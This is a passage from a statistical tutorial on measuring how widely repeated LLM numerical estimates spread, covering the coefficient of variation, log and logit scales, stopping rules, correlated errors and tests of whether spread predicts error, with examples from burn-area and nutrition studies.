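The CV and the range can give opposite impressions of how widely the same answers are spread. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) showed 153 photographs of burns to three models, five times each. The models estimated what percentage of the photograph the burn covered and what percentage of the patient's whole body surface.

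| Model | Photograph: mean CV | Photograph: median range | Body surface: mean CV | Body surface: median range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 25.0 points | 45.7% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 19.0 points | 43.1% | 1.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.4% | 5.0 points | 24.4% | 1.0 point |

Every model's estimates of the percentage of body surface burned had a much narrower range than its estimates of the percentage of the photograph covered by the burn, but a higher coefficient of variation (CV). The CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so small means produce large CVs, and the median burn covered only 2.5 percent of the body, compared with 17.75 percent of the photograph.

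The two measures also rank the first two models differently for consistency on the photographs. Gemini had a wider range than GPT-5.6 Sol but a lower CV, probably in part because it overestimated the burned area by more (16.8 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5). A larger mean lowers the CV, so a model can look more consistent because its estimates are too high.

For a decision about one patient, the absolute spread is more useful than the CV. Doctors use the Parkland formula to calculate how much fluid a burn patient needs in the first 24 hours: 4 millilitres × body weight in kilograms × percentage of body surface burned. For an 80-kilogram adult, each percentage point of burned surface adds 320 millilitres. Gemini's median range of 2.6 points corresponds to 832 millilitres, and Fable 5's range of 1 point to 320. A doctor can judge whether 832 millilitres matters, which is hard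 to do with a CV of 45.7 percent.

Relative measures can also exaggerate differences that have no practical importance. In the nutrition data, the final estimate for vitamin B7 in mature cheddar was 3.6 micrograms per 100 grams, against a reference value of 1.79. The error was 101 percent, but only 1.81 micrograms. Similarly, answers of 2, 3 and 4 micrograms have a CV of 0.33, but the disagreement would hardly affect anyone's diet.

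A user who knows how large an error is acceptable can divide the standard deviation by that tolerance to get a unitless number that does not depend on the mean. For example, if the tolerances are 10 grams for carbohydrate and 100 kilocalories for energy, standard deviations of 6 grams and 40 kilocalories become 0.6 and 0.4, so the carbohydrate estimate needs checking first. The CV is better for a first pass through many quantities without set tolerances, provided that a 10 percent difference matters about equally for all of them.

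Studies of consistency often report another statistic, the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to differences between runs:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

López Torres, Castañeda and Rivas (2026), in *Internal Consistency Does Not Validate an LLM-Assisted Nutrition Pipeline*, calculated the intraclass correlation for meals that adults in rural Colombia had described to a WhatsApp service. Among 191 descriptions that recurred, the correlation for energy was 0.71 without a photograph and 0.53 with one. A value of 1 would mean that a repeated description always got the same estimate.

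The intraclass correlation describes a whole set of questions, so it cannot identify a single doubtful estimate. It also depends on how varied the set is. If repeated estimates for the same meal have a standard deviation of 50 kilocalories, the intraclass correlation is 0.94 when the standard deviation between meals is 200 kilocalories, but 0.50 when it is 50. López Torres and colleagues likewise caution that their result depends on which descriptions happened to recur.

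### Where the CV misleads

A mean near zero makes the CV very large or undefined, even when the answers differ by a trivial amount. There is a limit if no answer is negative. The sum of the squares of such numbers is at most the square of their sum, $k^2\bar{x}^2$, so

$$s^2 = \frac{\sum x_i^2 - k\bar{x}^2}{k-1} \le \frac{k^2\bar{x}^2 - k\bar{x}^2}{k-1} = k\bar{x}^2$$

and the CV cannot exceed $\sqrt{k}$. It reaches this ceiling when all answers but one are zero. For five runs the ceiling is 2.236, or 224 percent. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), which ran each of its statements through a scoring system five times, reports a CV of exactly 224 percent for one of them. The likely explanation is that four runs gave zero and one did not. The CV would be the same whether the fifth value was 0.01 or 100.

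The ceiling also makes the CV insensitive to the size of very large outliers. With answers of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10,000, the CV is 2.22. Replacing the 10,000 with a billion raises it only to 2.24.

The robust CV divides by the median, so it is undefined when the median is zero. Izzard and colleagues therefore set the score to 1 if every answer is zero, and to 0 if the median is zero but some answers are not. As a result, similar sets of answers can get very different scores. Answers of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 grams get a score of 0, while 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 get a score of 1, because the median is now 0.1 and the MAD is zero. Izzard and colleagues treat a zero as a claim that the nutrient is absent. That makes sense for alcohol, where a trace may matter to the person eating the food, but for most other nutrients a difference of a tenth of a gram is no reason to reject an estimate.

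The table shows three other cases in which the CV changes although the disagreement stays the same.

| Quantity | Answers | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in °C | 9, 10, 11 | 1 | 0.10 |
| The same temperatures in °F | 48.2, 50, 51.8 | 1.8 | 0.036 |
| The same temperatures in kelvin | 282.15, 283.15, 284.15 | 1 | 0.0035 |
| Annual growth of a stagnant town (%) | −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.84 | 4.2 |
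| Annual growth of a booming town (%) | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Log₁₀ of solubility in moles per litre | −5.2, −5.0, −4.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Log₁₀ of the same solubility in millimoles per litre | −2.2, −2.0, −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Zero degrees Celsius is an arbitrary point, so dividing by a Celsius temperature has no physical meaning. The choice of unit could even decide whether an estimate passes. Izzard and colleagues accept a score of 0.90 or more, and the three temperatures score 0.87 in Celsius but 0.95 in Fahrenheit. Calendar years also have an arbitrary zero. Gemini's answers for the founding year of Kreeda Bharti were 1991.7 ± 8.4. If 8.4 is a standard deviation, the CV is only 0.4 percent, although an error of eight years is large for a modern organization.

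Growth rates can be positive or negative, so their mean can be near zero even when no answer is near zero. The model in the table is equally uncertain about both towns, but the CV is 26 times larger for the stagnant town.

Chemists usually state solubility as a logarithm, and the zero of a logarithmic scale depends on the unit. Switching from moles to millimoles adds 3 to every answer and changes the coefficient of variation (CV) from 0.04 to 0.10. For all three kinds of quantity, the standard deviation works well without dividing it by the mean, because an uncertainty of 1 degree, 0.84 percentage points or 0.2 log units is easy to interpret.

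### Orders of magnitude and probabilities

When answers differ by large factors, the standard deviation of their logarithms is a better measure than the CV. Suppose five runs put the number of piano tuners in a city at 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The mean is 174 and the standard deviation is 195, so one standard deviation below the mean is negative. The base-10 logarithms are 1.30, 1.70, 2.00, 2.30 and 2.70, with a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Converting back gives a central estimate of $10^2 = 100$ tuners and a spread of a factor of $10^{0.54} \approx 3.5$ in either direction, or about 29 to 345 tuners.

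Changing the unit adds the same amount to every logarithm, so the standard deviation of the logarithms stays the same. When the answers are close together, it makes little difference whether this measure or the coefficient of variation (CV) is used. For the five stew answers, the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.45 and the CV is 0.44.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* used logarithms because the true answers to its questions ranged from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$. It combined repeated answers with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back, as in the piano example. There were still outliers on the log scale. The median error of a single answer was 1.86 orders of magnitude, but the largest was 142, so the study capped errors at five orders of magnitude when averaging them. Using the MAD of the logarithms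 similarly limits the effect of outliers on the measured spread. In the piano example, the MAD is 0.30, and multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 0.45, or a factor of 2.8.

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the study used only the 529 of 557 questions whose true answer was positive and finite. If a model answers zero to one of these questions, that answer must be counted separately, like a refusal.

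Probabilities need a different conversion because they have a limit at each end. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose three runs estimate the chance of one event at 1, 2 and 5 percent, and the chance of another at 48, 50 and 52 percent. The standard deviation is about 2 percentage points for both. But 1 percent means odds of 99 to 1 against, and 5 percent means 19 to 1, so the odds for the first event vary by a factor of about five, while those for the second are nearly the same. The standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.83 for the first event and 0.08 for the second.

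The CV would be a particularly bad choice here. For the same forecasts, it is 0.78 for the chance that the first event happens but 0.02 for the chance that it does not. The standard deviation of the log-odds is the same for both, because switching from an event to its opposite only changes the sign of the log-odds.

*Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (2026) tabulates how the log-odds and probability scales relate when log-odds follow a normal distribution. When the standard deviation in log-odds is 0.5, the standard deviation of the probability is 11.8 percentage points for a distribution centred on 50 percent, 3.9 points for one centred on about 92 percent, and 0.4 points for one centred on about 99 percent. A fixed limit on the spread in percentage points would therefore favour forecasts near 0 and 100 percent.

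For a decision that depends only on the expected loss, percentage points are a better unit than log-odds. If an event would cost $1,000, raising its probability from 1 to 5 percent adds $40 to the expected loss, the same as raising it from 48 to 52 percent.

Murphy measures disagreement between trials by the standard deviation of their log-odds, and tested pulling the combined forecast towards a prior estimate when this spread was large. The setting that did best on the test questions made no such adjustment. Two details of the system affect the spread. It limits submitted forecasts to between 2 and 98 percent, which avoids the infinite log-odds of 0 and 100 percent but makes forecasts of 0.1 and 2 percent identical. It also records a failed trial as 50 percent, or log-odds of zero. If four trials give 95 percent and the fifth fails, the standard deviation is 1.32, although the four real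 forecasts are identical.

### Rounding, ties and separate clusters

Models often give round numbers. López Torres and colleagues found that 92 percent of the non-zero energy estimates in their data ended in 0 or 5, compared with the 20 percent expected if every final digit were equally common. Rounding can erase a small spread or enlarge it. If a model rounds to the nearest 10 kilocalories, estimates of 416, 418, 420, 421 and 423 all become 420, with no spread. Estimates of 413, 414, 415, 416 and 417 are closer together, but they become 410, 410, 420, 420 and 420, with a standard deviation of 5.5.

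A measured spread of zero means only that any variation was too small to show after rounding. A program that sorts items by spread should treat all such items as tied. Asking the model for another decimal place may separate them, but the extra digit could be arbitrary.

The MAD produces even more zeros, because it is zero whenever more than half of the answers are the same. The almond answers get a perfect score although one of them differs. Answers of 10, 10, 10, 40 and 90 would also get a perfect score, although they are clearly inconsistent. The number of distinct answers and the range both reveal such cases and are easy to record alongside the score.

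When the answers form two clusters, no single number can describe them. The ambiguous question about the fish stew produced 9, 10, 11, 30 and 33 grams, because some runs answered per 100 grams and others per bowl. The mean of 18.6 is not close to any answer. The median is 11 and the score is 0.79, which suggests moderate uncertainty about a value near 11. If one more run had answered per bowl, the five answers might have been 9, 10, 30, 31 and 33. The median would then rise to 30 and the score to 0.87.

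Sorting the answers and looking for a large gap reveals the clusters. The ratio between their values may suggest the cause. A factor of 1,000 points to confusion between litres and millilitres or grams and milligrams, and a factor of 10 points to a misplaced decimal point. For questions with a fixed list of options, Izzard and colleagues suggest comparing the shares of the two most common answers, since a small difference shows that the model does not clearly favour either. The same comparison works for clusters of numbers. If three answers fall in one cluster and two in the other, the shares differ by only 20 percentage points, and the useful result is "about 10 or about 31", with the number of runs that gave each.

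### How coding choices change the CV

Sometimes one of the clusters contains no numbers. The glycaemic index, which measures how quickly a food raises blood sugar, does not apply to foods without carbohydrate, such as olive oil. Izzard and colleagues therefore let the model answer that the index is not applicable, and they calculate two scores. The first measures agreement on whether the index applies. It is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the majority's share of the runs, so an even split gives 0. The second is the usual score for the numerical answers. The final score is the product of the two, so disagreement about whether the index applies lowers it even when the numbers nearly agree. If seven of ten runs give a number and those numbers have a score of 0.95, the final score is $0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.38$.

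In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten small and medium-sized models for quantities such as river lengths and city populations, and also which of two rivers was longer or which of two cities was larger. They asked for each quantity in three different wordings and calculated the CV of the three answers, counting missing answers as zero. The models always chose the most likely token, so this CV measures sensitivity to wording, not the randomness of repeated runs.

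Lehmann and colleagues give 500, 1,000 and 1,500 as an example of answers with a CV of about 0.4. That figure comes from dividing by $k$ in the formula for the standard deviation. Dividing by $k-1$ gives 0.5, which is 22 percent higher. With five answers, the difference is 12 percent. A threshold from one study may therefore not suit another that uses the other formula.

Counting missing answers as zero has a much larger effect:

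| Three answers | Treatment of missing answers | CV, dividing by $k$ | CV, dividing by $k-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 1,000, 1,500 | None missing | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1,000, 1,000, missing | Left out | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000, 1,000, missing | Counted as 0 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 1,000, missing, missing | Counted as 0 | 1.41 | 1.73 |

Two identical answers and one missing answer produce a higher CV than three answers that differ by up to a factor of three. Lehmann and colleagues intended this as a penalty for models that give a number for some wordings but not for others. The penalty is reasonable, but it means the CV no longer distinguishes a model whose answers vary from one that sometimes fails to answer.

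How missing answers are treated also affects comparisons between models. For Llama3-8B, the share of failures averaged 11.4 percent across the ten sets of questions and reached 47.6 percent on one of them. The other nine models averaged less than 4 percent. Lehmann and colleagues found that smaller models tended to have higher CVs. Missing answers are unlikely to explain that trend by themselves, but they could easily explain a high CV for Llama3-8B on the set where nearly half its answers were missing.

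When an answer contained several numbers, the parser kept the one closest to the true value. This avoided mistakes such as reading the year in "In 2023, the population was..." as the population. But the rule requires the true value, which someone who needs an estimate does not have. It also pulls the extracted numbers towards the truth and therefore closer together, lowering both the error and the CV for the same items. That could make spread look like a better guide to error than it is. A rule that does not use the true value, such as taking the number next to the requested unit, avoids the problem.

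## Choosing the number of queries

Five answers are enough to calculate a spread, but another five from the same model could give a very different one. More runs make the spread more reliable, but a rule for when to stop can introduce its own errors.

### How noisy a measured spread is

Suppose a model's answers to a question follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of $k$ of them. Over many sets of $k$ answers, $s$ itself varies, with a standard deviation of roughly

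$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(k-1)}}$$

The table gives the exact figures and shows how often the more consistent of two items would have the larger spread, putting them in the wrong order.

| Runs per item | Variation in $s$, relative to $\sigma$ | Wrong order if one true spread is 1.5 times the other | Wrong order if it is twice the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 31% | 20% |
| 5 | 34% | 23% | 10% |
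| 10 | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| 20 | 16% | 4% | 0.2% |

The five answers for the fish stew have a standard deviation of 5.3 grams. If the answers are normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is 3.2 to 15.3 grams. If twenty answers had the same standard deviation, the interval would be 4.1 to 7.8 grams.

The noise matters most at the ends of a ranking. If 50 foods all had the same true spread and each was run five times, the measured spread of the last food in the ranking would still typically be about six times that of the first. Checking the ten foods with the largest measured spread would then be no better than checking ten at random.

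A noisy ranking also weakens any correlation between spread and error. This may partly explain why *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* found that, on data the models had not memorised, the spread of three predictions usually ranked errors less well than the models' stated uncertainty.

Real answers often include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, which makes the standard deviation even noisier. The median absolute deviation (MAD) resists extreme values, but when answers are normally distributed, it needs about 2.7 times as many runs to be as precise as the standard deviation.

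Estimating the central value well takes far fewer runs than estimating the spread. If the CV is 10 percent, the average of five answers varies by only about 4.5 percent, while their standard deviation varies by 34 percent. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) found the same difference in the lengths of model outputs. For 1,000 prompts, it compared estimates from a few repetitions with estimates from 100. The estimate of the centre was accurate after a few repetitions, but the estimate of the spread kept improving with more, and the study used 20 as a compromise between accuracy and computation.

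Advice on how many runs give a stable average does not establish how many are needed to measure the spread. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) recommends about 50 runs per image for a stable mean score, based on 5,000 runs of one image. The error fell gradually, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, with no natural cutoff, so the choice of 50 depends on how much error is acceptable.

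Some measures of uncertainty need fewer samples. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) tested a measure based on the entropy of whole generated sequences, running ten tests on each of 50 mathematics problems. With only eight samples per test, the rankings from two tests had an average rank correlation of 0.964. This shows that the ranking is repeatable, but not that it identifies wrong answers.

Users of models with public weights may be able to estimate the spread without repeated runs. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, had Llama-2-7B continue series of numbers. They trained small networks to predict the distribution of the model's answers from its internal state after it had read the series. The predicted spread closely matched the spread of 100 sampled answers. Training the networks still required repeated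 sampling, and users of closed models have no access to the internal state.

### The 50-sample nutrition study

Izzard and colleagues tested how quickly agreement between answers stabilizes by asking OpenAI's gpt-5-mini for every value 50 times. They used the default temperature of 1 and the lowest reasoning effort, and sent each request in a fresh context. The 30 ingredients were 8 staples, 10 cooked or otherwise transformed foods and 12 uncommon foods.

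For each ingredient, the model estimated 140 nutrients and answered nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the food was free of alcohol. It also estimated the glycaemic index, the cost per 100 grams and a reference quantity, which is a natural unit such as one slice of bread. There were 152 fields per ingredient, 4,560 ingredient-field pairs in total and 228,000 responses. The model declined to answer in 28 percent of the responses. For nutrients, it declined 17 percent of the time on staples and 47 percent on uncommon foods.

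The team then worked out when its normal stopping rule would have accepted each row. The rule requires at least five usable answers and accepts the estimate as soon as the confidence score reaches 0.90. For a nutrient, this means a robust CV of about 0.11 or less. For a yes-or-no question, scored like the question of whether the glycaemic index applies, it means at least 95 percent agreement, such as five out of five answers or 19 out of 20. A row that has not passed after 20 queries goes to a web search, and then to a person if the search fails. Five refusals in a row or three unreadable answers also end the sampling.

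By this rule, 52.3 percent of the rows passed at the minimum of five answers, 64.4 percent had passed by 20 and 69.2 percent by 50. The results varied widely between types of field:

| Field | Rows | Passed by 20 | Passed by 50 | Score of at least 0.90 on all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 270 | 92.6% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Reference quantity | 30 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Glycaemic index | 30 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
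| Cost per 100 g | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Nutrients | 4,200 | 62.2% | 67.3% | 52.4% |

These figures support a limit of about 20 queries. Going from 20 to 50 queries multiplied the cost by 2.5, but only another 5.1 percent of the nutrient rows passed. If the answers still disagree after 20 queries, more queries rarely help, and the money is better spent on outside evidence.

The figures give less support for the minimum of five. A row passed if its score reached 0.90 at any point, even if it later fell. For cost, 25 of the 30 rows passed, but only 15 scored at least 0.90 across all 50 answers.

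### Lucky agreement

Of the 2,937 rows that passed within 20 queries, 619 (21.1 percent) ended with a score below 0.90. The share was 43.5 percent for cost, 22.9 percent for nutrients, and about 3 percent for the other three types of field combined. Izzard and colleagues point out that a later fall in agreement does not prove the accepted value wrong. Some of the scores may also have fallen only slightly, for example from 0.91 to 0.89.

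Such reversals are expected when a rule stops at the first success. The rule checks the score after every usable answer from the fifth onward, so an inconsistent item has up to 16 chances to pass. Sampling continues while the answers disagree but stops once they happen to agree, so no later answer can reveal the inconsistency.

Suppose a model estimates a food's protein content at 10 grams in 40 percent of runs, 7 grams in 30 percent and 14 grams in 30 percent. Over many runs, the median is 10, the MAD is 3 and the score is 0.69, so the estimate should fail. But the MAD of five answers is zero whenever at least three match, which happens 64 percent of the time. The estimate then passes with a perfect score, and in about half of these cases the accepted value is 7 or 14. With a single check after 20 answers, the estimate would pass 16 percent of the time.

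Confirmation samples reduce the problem. After an item passes, the user collects five new answers and accepts the estimate only if they score at least 0.90 and their median is within 10 percent of the first median. The unstable item in the example would pass both checks only 15 percent of the time. An item for which the model answers 10 grams in 90 percent of runs would still pass both 98 percent of the time. The second check should use only the new answers, because the first five were selected because they agreed. Izzard and colleagues suggest studying confirmation samples and field-specific minimums in future work, and recommend testing such rules against reference values as well as later agreement.

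A narrow spread needs confirmation more than a wide one does, because a small sample can easily miss variation that exists but rarely shows a lot of variation when there is little. If an item's true standard deviation is exactly at the acceptable limit and its answers are normally distributed, the standard deviation of five runs will be less than half the limit 9 percent of the time, but more than twice the limit only 0.3 percent of the time. The nutrition rule adds queries for items that look inconsistent, although the ones that look consistent are more likely to be misleading.

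Some stopping rules remain valid however often someone checks the results. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for testing whether a chosen answer is the model's most common one. In a simplified version with a single rival answer, a running total starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 each time the model gives the chosen answer and by 0.5 each time it gives the rival. If the chosen answer is no more common than the rival, the total is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight chosen answers in a row would be enough to pass 20 and stop ($1.5^8 = 25.6$), but five would not ($1.5^5 = 7.6$). The full method also protects against rivals that have not appeared yet.

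To adapt this idea to quantities, a user could choose a value from a few pilot runs, then count later answers within 10 percent of it as matches and all others as mismatches. Reaching 20 would be evidence that more than half of the model's answers lie in that range. Ota and colleagues emphasise that this kind of certificate concerns what the model usually answers, which may be wrong.

Early stopping is easier for votes. In a planned vote of 16, an answer with nine votes has already won. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) found that stopping at that point reduced calls by 22 percent and that a more refined rule reduced them by 28 percent, with no change to any result under either rule. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also used the model's confidence in each answer, and cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7 with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote.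 A standard deviation cannot be settled early in this way, because a single extreme answer can still raise it by any amount.

### More samples for reasoning models

Repeated runs take a lot of compute on reasoning models because every run produces a long chain of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, studied how much each additional run helps. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on three tasks in mathematics, eight in science and engineering, and six in a group they call humanities, which includes law and business. Each model answered every question ten times and stated its confidence each time. They then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of those ten answers to simulate fewer runs.

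The table compares three signals. Self-consistency is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Stated confidence is the confidence the model reported, averaged over those runs. The combined signal is the plain average of the two. For each signal, the table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A useless signal would get 50 percent.

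| Subject | Signal | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Self-consistency | – | 70.6% | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| | Stated confidence | 71.3% | 73.4% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| | Combined | – | 84.2% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Science | Self-consistency | – | 66.6% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| | Stated confidence | 73.8% | 75.8% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| | Combined | – | 80.2% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
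| Humanities | Self-consistency | – | 63.3% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| | Stated confidence | 68.5% | 70.4% | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| | Combined | – | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

In all three groups, combining self-consistency and stated confidence from two runs worked better than using either signal alone from eight runs. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals were included. Self-consistency did worse than stated confidence on average, but better on competition mathematics and law.

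Self-consistency is weak with two runs partly because the answers can only match or differ, so many questions get the same score. Stated confidence can separate these questions. The two signals also became more correlated as the number of runs grew, so combining them helped less.

This study scored every answer as right or wrong, and most questions were multiple choice, so applying its results to open-ended quantities is an inference. Two numerical answers can differ by any amount, so they tie less often than votes do, but a standard deviation calculated from two normally distributed answers varies by about 60 percent of the true value. Asking for a stated uncertainty in each run seems sensible because it adds little to the cost, but the gain for quantities could be quite different from the gain in this study.

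### Independent runs with shared errors

Runs in fresh contexts are independent given the question, yet they share the model's systematic error. For any one question, that error is a fixed number. Across many questions it varies, so two answers to the same question tend to be wrong in the same direction, and their errors have a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

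Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the systematic errors across questions and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the random errors. The average of $k$ runs has an error variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/k$. Averaging $k_{\text{eff}}$ answers with unrelated errors would give $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2)/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

which approaches $1/\rho$ as the number of runs grows.

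For example, if systematic errors have a standard deviation of 6 grams across foods and random errors have one of 4 grams, $\rho$ is 0.69. For accuracy, five runs are then worth 1.3 answers with unrelated errors, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.44. All five runs still count in full when measuring how much the model's answers to one question vary.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) show in *Realized versus Population Reliability* how mixing up these two uses can mislead. They tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a preselected answer more than half the time on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Averaged over all the problems, it gave that answer less than half the time. Yet a stopping rule applied to each problem separately certified 24 percent of them as above the one-half threshold. Those certificates can be valid for the individual problems, but they are not evidence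 that the model is consistent on AIME problems in general.

Ignoring the dependence can also make a model look much more accurate than it is. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models. Each model judged ten times whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlation between judgments of the same response ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments therefore provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

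Zhang and Martinez then estimated the models' error rates from patterns of agreement alone, without human labels. The usual statistical method assumes that repeated judgments are independent once the true answer is known. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, its 95 percent interval for the rate of wrongly accepted responses did not contain the rate based on human labels, and it underestimated the sum of the wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates.

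This happens because a model that wrongly accepts a response often does so all ten times. If each judgment had an independent 15 percent chance of being a wrong acceptance, ten in a row would happen about six times in a billion, so the method treats the response as right and counts the repeated mistake as ten correct judgments. More runs do not help. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 0.25, the method's estimate was too low by about 0.22 with either three or twenty judgments.

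Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model in which the chance of acceptance can vary from item to item, even among items with the same true answer. With this model, the share of intervals that contained the true rate of wrong acceptances rose from zero to 90 percent on the balanced set and 57 percent on a harder one. But the model requires at least five judgments per item, and in the simulations with a correlation of 0.9 it still underestimated the total error rate by about 0.19.

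The same mistake is easy to make with quantities. The five answers for the protein bar (15, 15, 15, 15 and 16) have a mean of 15.2 grams and a standard error of 0.2, which gives a 95 percent interval of 14.6 to 15.8 grams. This interval estimates the model's average answer, and it excludes the true value of 9 grams.

### Fixed and two-stage sampling compared

A fixed number of runs is simple and avoids the bias of early stopping. A two-stage scheme starts with a few runs for every item and adds more only for items where they could change the decision.

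Suppose someone needs 1,000 estimates. After five runs each, 520 have a spread within the acceptable limit, about the same share as in the nutrition study. Another 180 have a spread of up to twice the limit, and the remaining 300 have a larger spread. The last two figures are invented.

One two-stage scheme accepts the 520 items and brings the other 480 up to 20 runs each. Another runs each of the 520 five more times to confirm the result. If a fifth of them fail, those 104 items get ten more runs each. This scheme also brings the 180 borderline items up to 20 runs each and sends the other 300 straight to a person or a web search, because a spread that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

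| Scheme | Calculation | Calls | Cost at $0.001 per call | Cost at $0.10 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs for all | 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 | $5 | $500 |
| Twenty runs for all | 1,000 × 20 | 20,000 | $20 | $2,000 |
| More runs for items that fail | 5,000 + 480 × 15 | 12,200 | $12.20 | $1,220 |
| Confirmation for items that pass | 5,000 + 520 × 5 + 180 × 15 + 104 × 10 | 11,340 | $11.34 | $1,134 |

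The confirmation scheme costs slightly less than the one without confirmation and protects better against answers that agree by chance. But at $0.001 per call, roughly what Izzard and colleagues paid, it saves less than $9 compared with running everything twenty times, which is hardly worth the extra complexity. At $0.10 per call, which is possible for a long chain of reasoning, it saves $866.

The balance changes when the goal is to measure a model's average performance on a test set, because each new test item also needs a reference value. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculated the best number of runs per item for a fixed budget. If preparing an item costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$, it is

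$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs on the same item and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items. They measured both by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. About 80 percent of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so extra runs added little. With their typical ratio of 0.28 between the two variances, an item that costs as much as 100 runs justifies about five runs.

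Reference values can take a lot of work to find, which favours doing more runs on each item over adding items. Izzard and colleagues, for example, spent several weeks researching values for 30 ingredients. The formula also minimises only the error of an average score. Testing whether spread predicts error requires enough runs on each item for a usable estimate of its spread, which may be more than the formula suggests.

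## Testing whether spread predicts error

Wang, Wei and colleagues found the link between agreement and accuracy using arithmetic word problems. Anyone who wants to rely on spread for foods or molecules has to test it on ones whose true values are known.

### Error by spread band

The tester collects repeated answers for a set of items that have reference values, then calculates each item's spread and the error of the estimate people will actually use. If people will use the median of five runs, the tester should score that median. Scoring single runs would make the link between spread and error look stronger, because a single run's error includes the scatter that the spread measures.

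The tester then sorts the items by spread, divides them into bands of equal size, and reports each band's number of items, median error and share of estimates within a chosen tolerance. The table illustrates this with invented protein estimates for twelve foods, including the almonds, protein bar and fish stew from earlier. The brackets give each food's CV and the error of its median estimate.

| Band | Foods | Median error | Within 10% |
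|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Rice (0.01, 4%), almonds (0.02, 0%), protein bar (0.03, 67%), lentils (0.04, 6%) | 5% | 3 of 4 |
| Middle | Cheddar (0.06, 3%), salmon (0.08, 12%), tofu (0.10, 9%), hummus (0.13, 20%) | 10.5% | 2 of 4 |
| Wide | Granola (0.18, 15%), dumplings (0.25, 7%), meat pie (0.33, 45%), fish stew (0.44, 22%) | 18.5% | 1 of 4 |

Spread helps predict error here, since the median error in the wide band is more than three times that in the narrow band. But the largest error is in the narrow band, and the median doesn't reflect it. The mean errors, from the narrow band to the wide one, are 19, 11 and 22 percent, so the largest error in each band is worth reporting too.

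The rank correlation between CV and error across the whole table is 0.55. Without the protein bar it would be 0.84, so a single food can change the result a great deal in a set this small.

For selective prediction, the useful figure is the error that remains when someone keeps only the most consistent items:

| Retained share | Foods kept | Median error | Mean error | Lowest possible mean error |
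|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 10.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 9 | 9% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 6 | 5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 3 | 4% | 23.7% | 2.3% |

The last column shows the best possible result, obtained by ranking the foods by their actual errors, which nobody could do in practice. Choosing foods at random would leave the mean error at 17.5 percent on average. Choosing them by spread gives a slightly lower mean error until only three foods remain, one of which is the protein bar.

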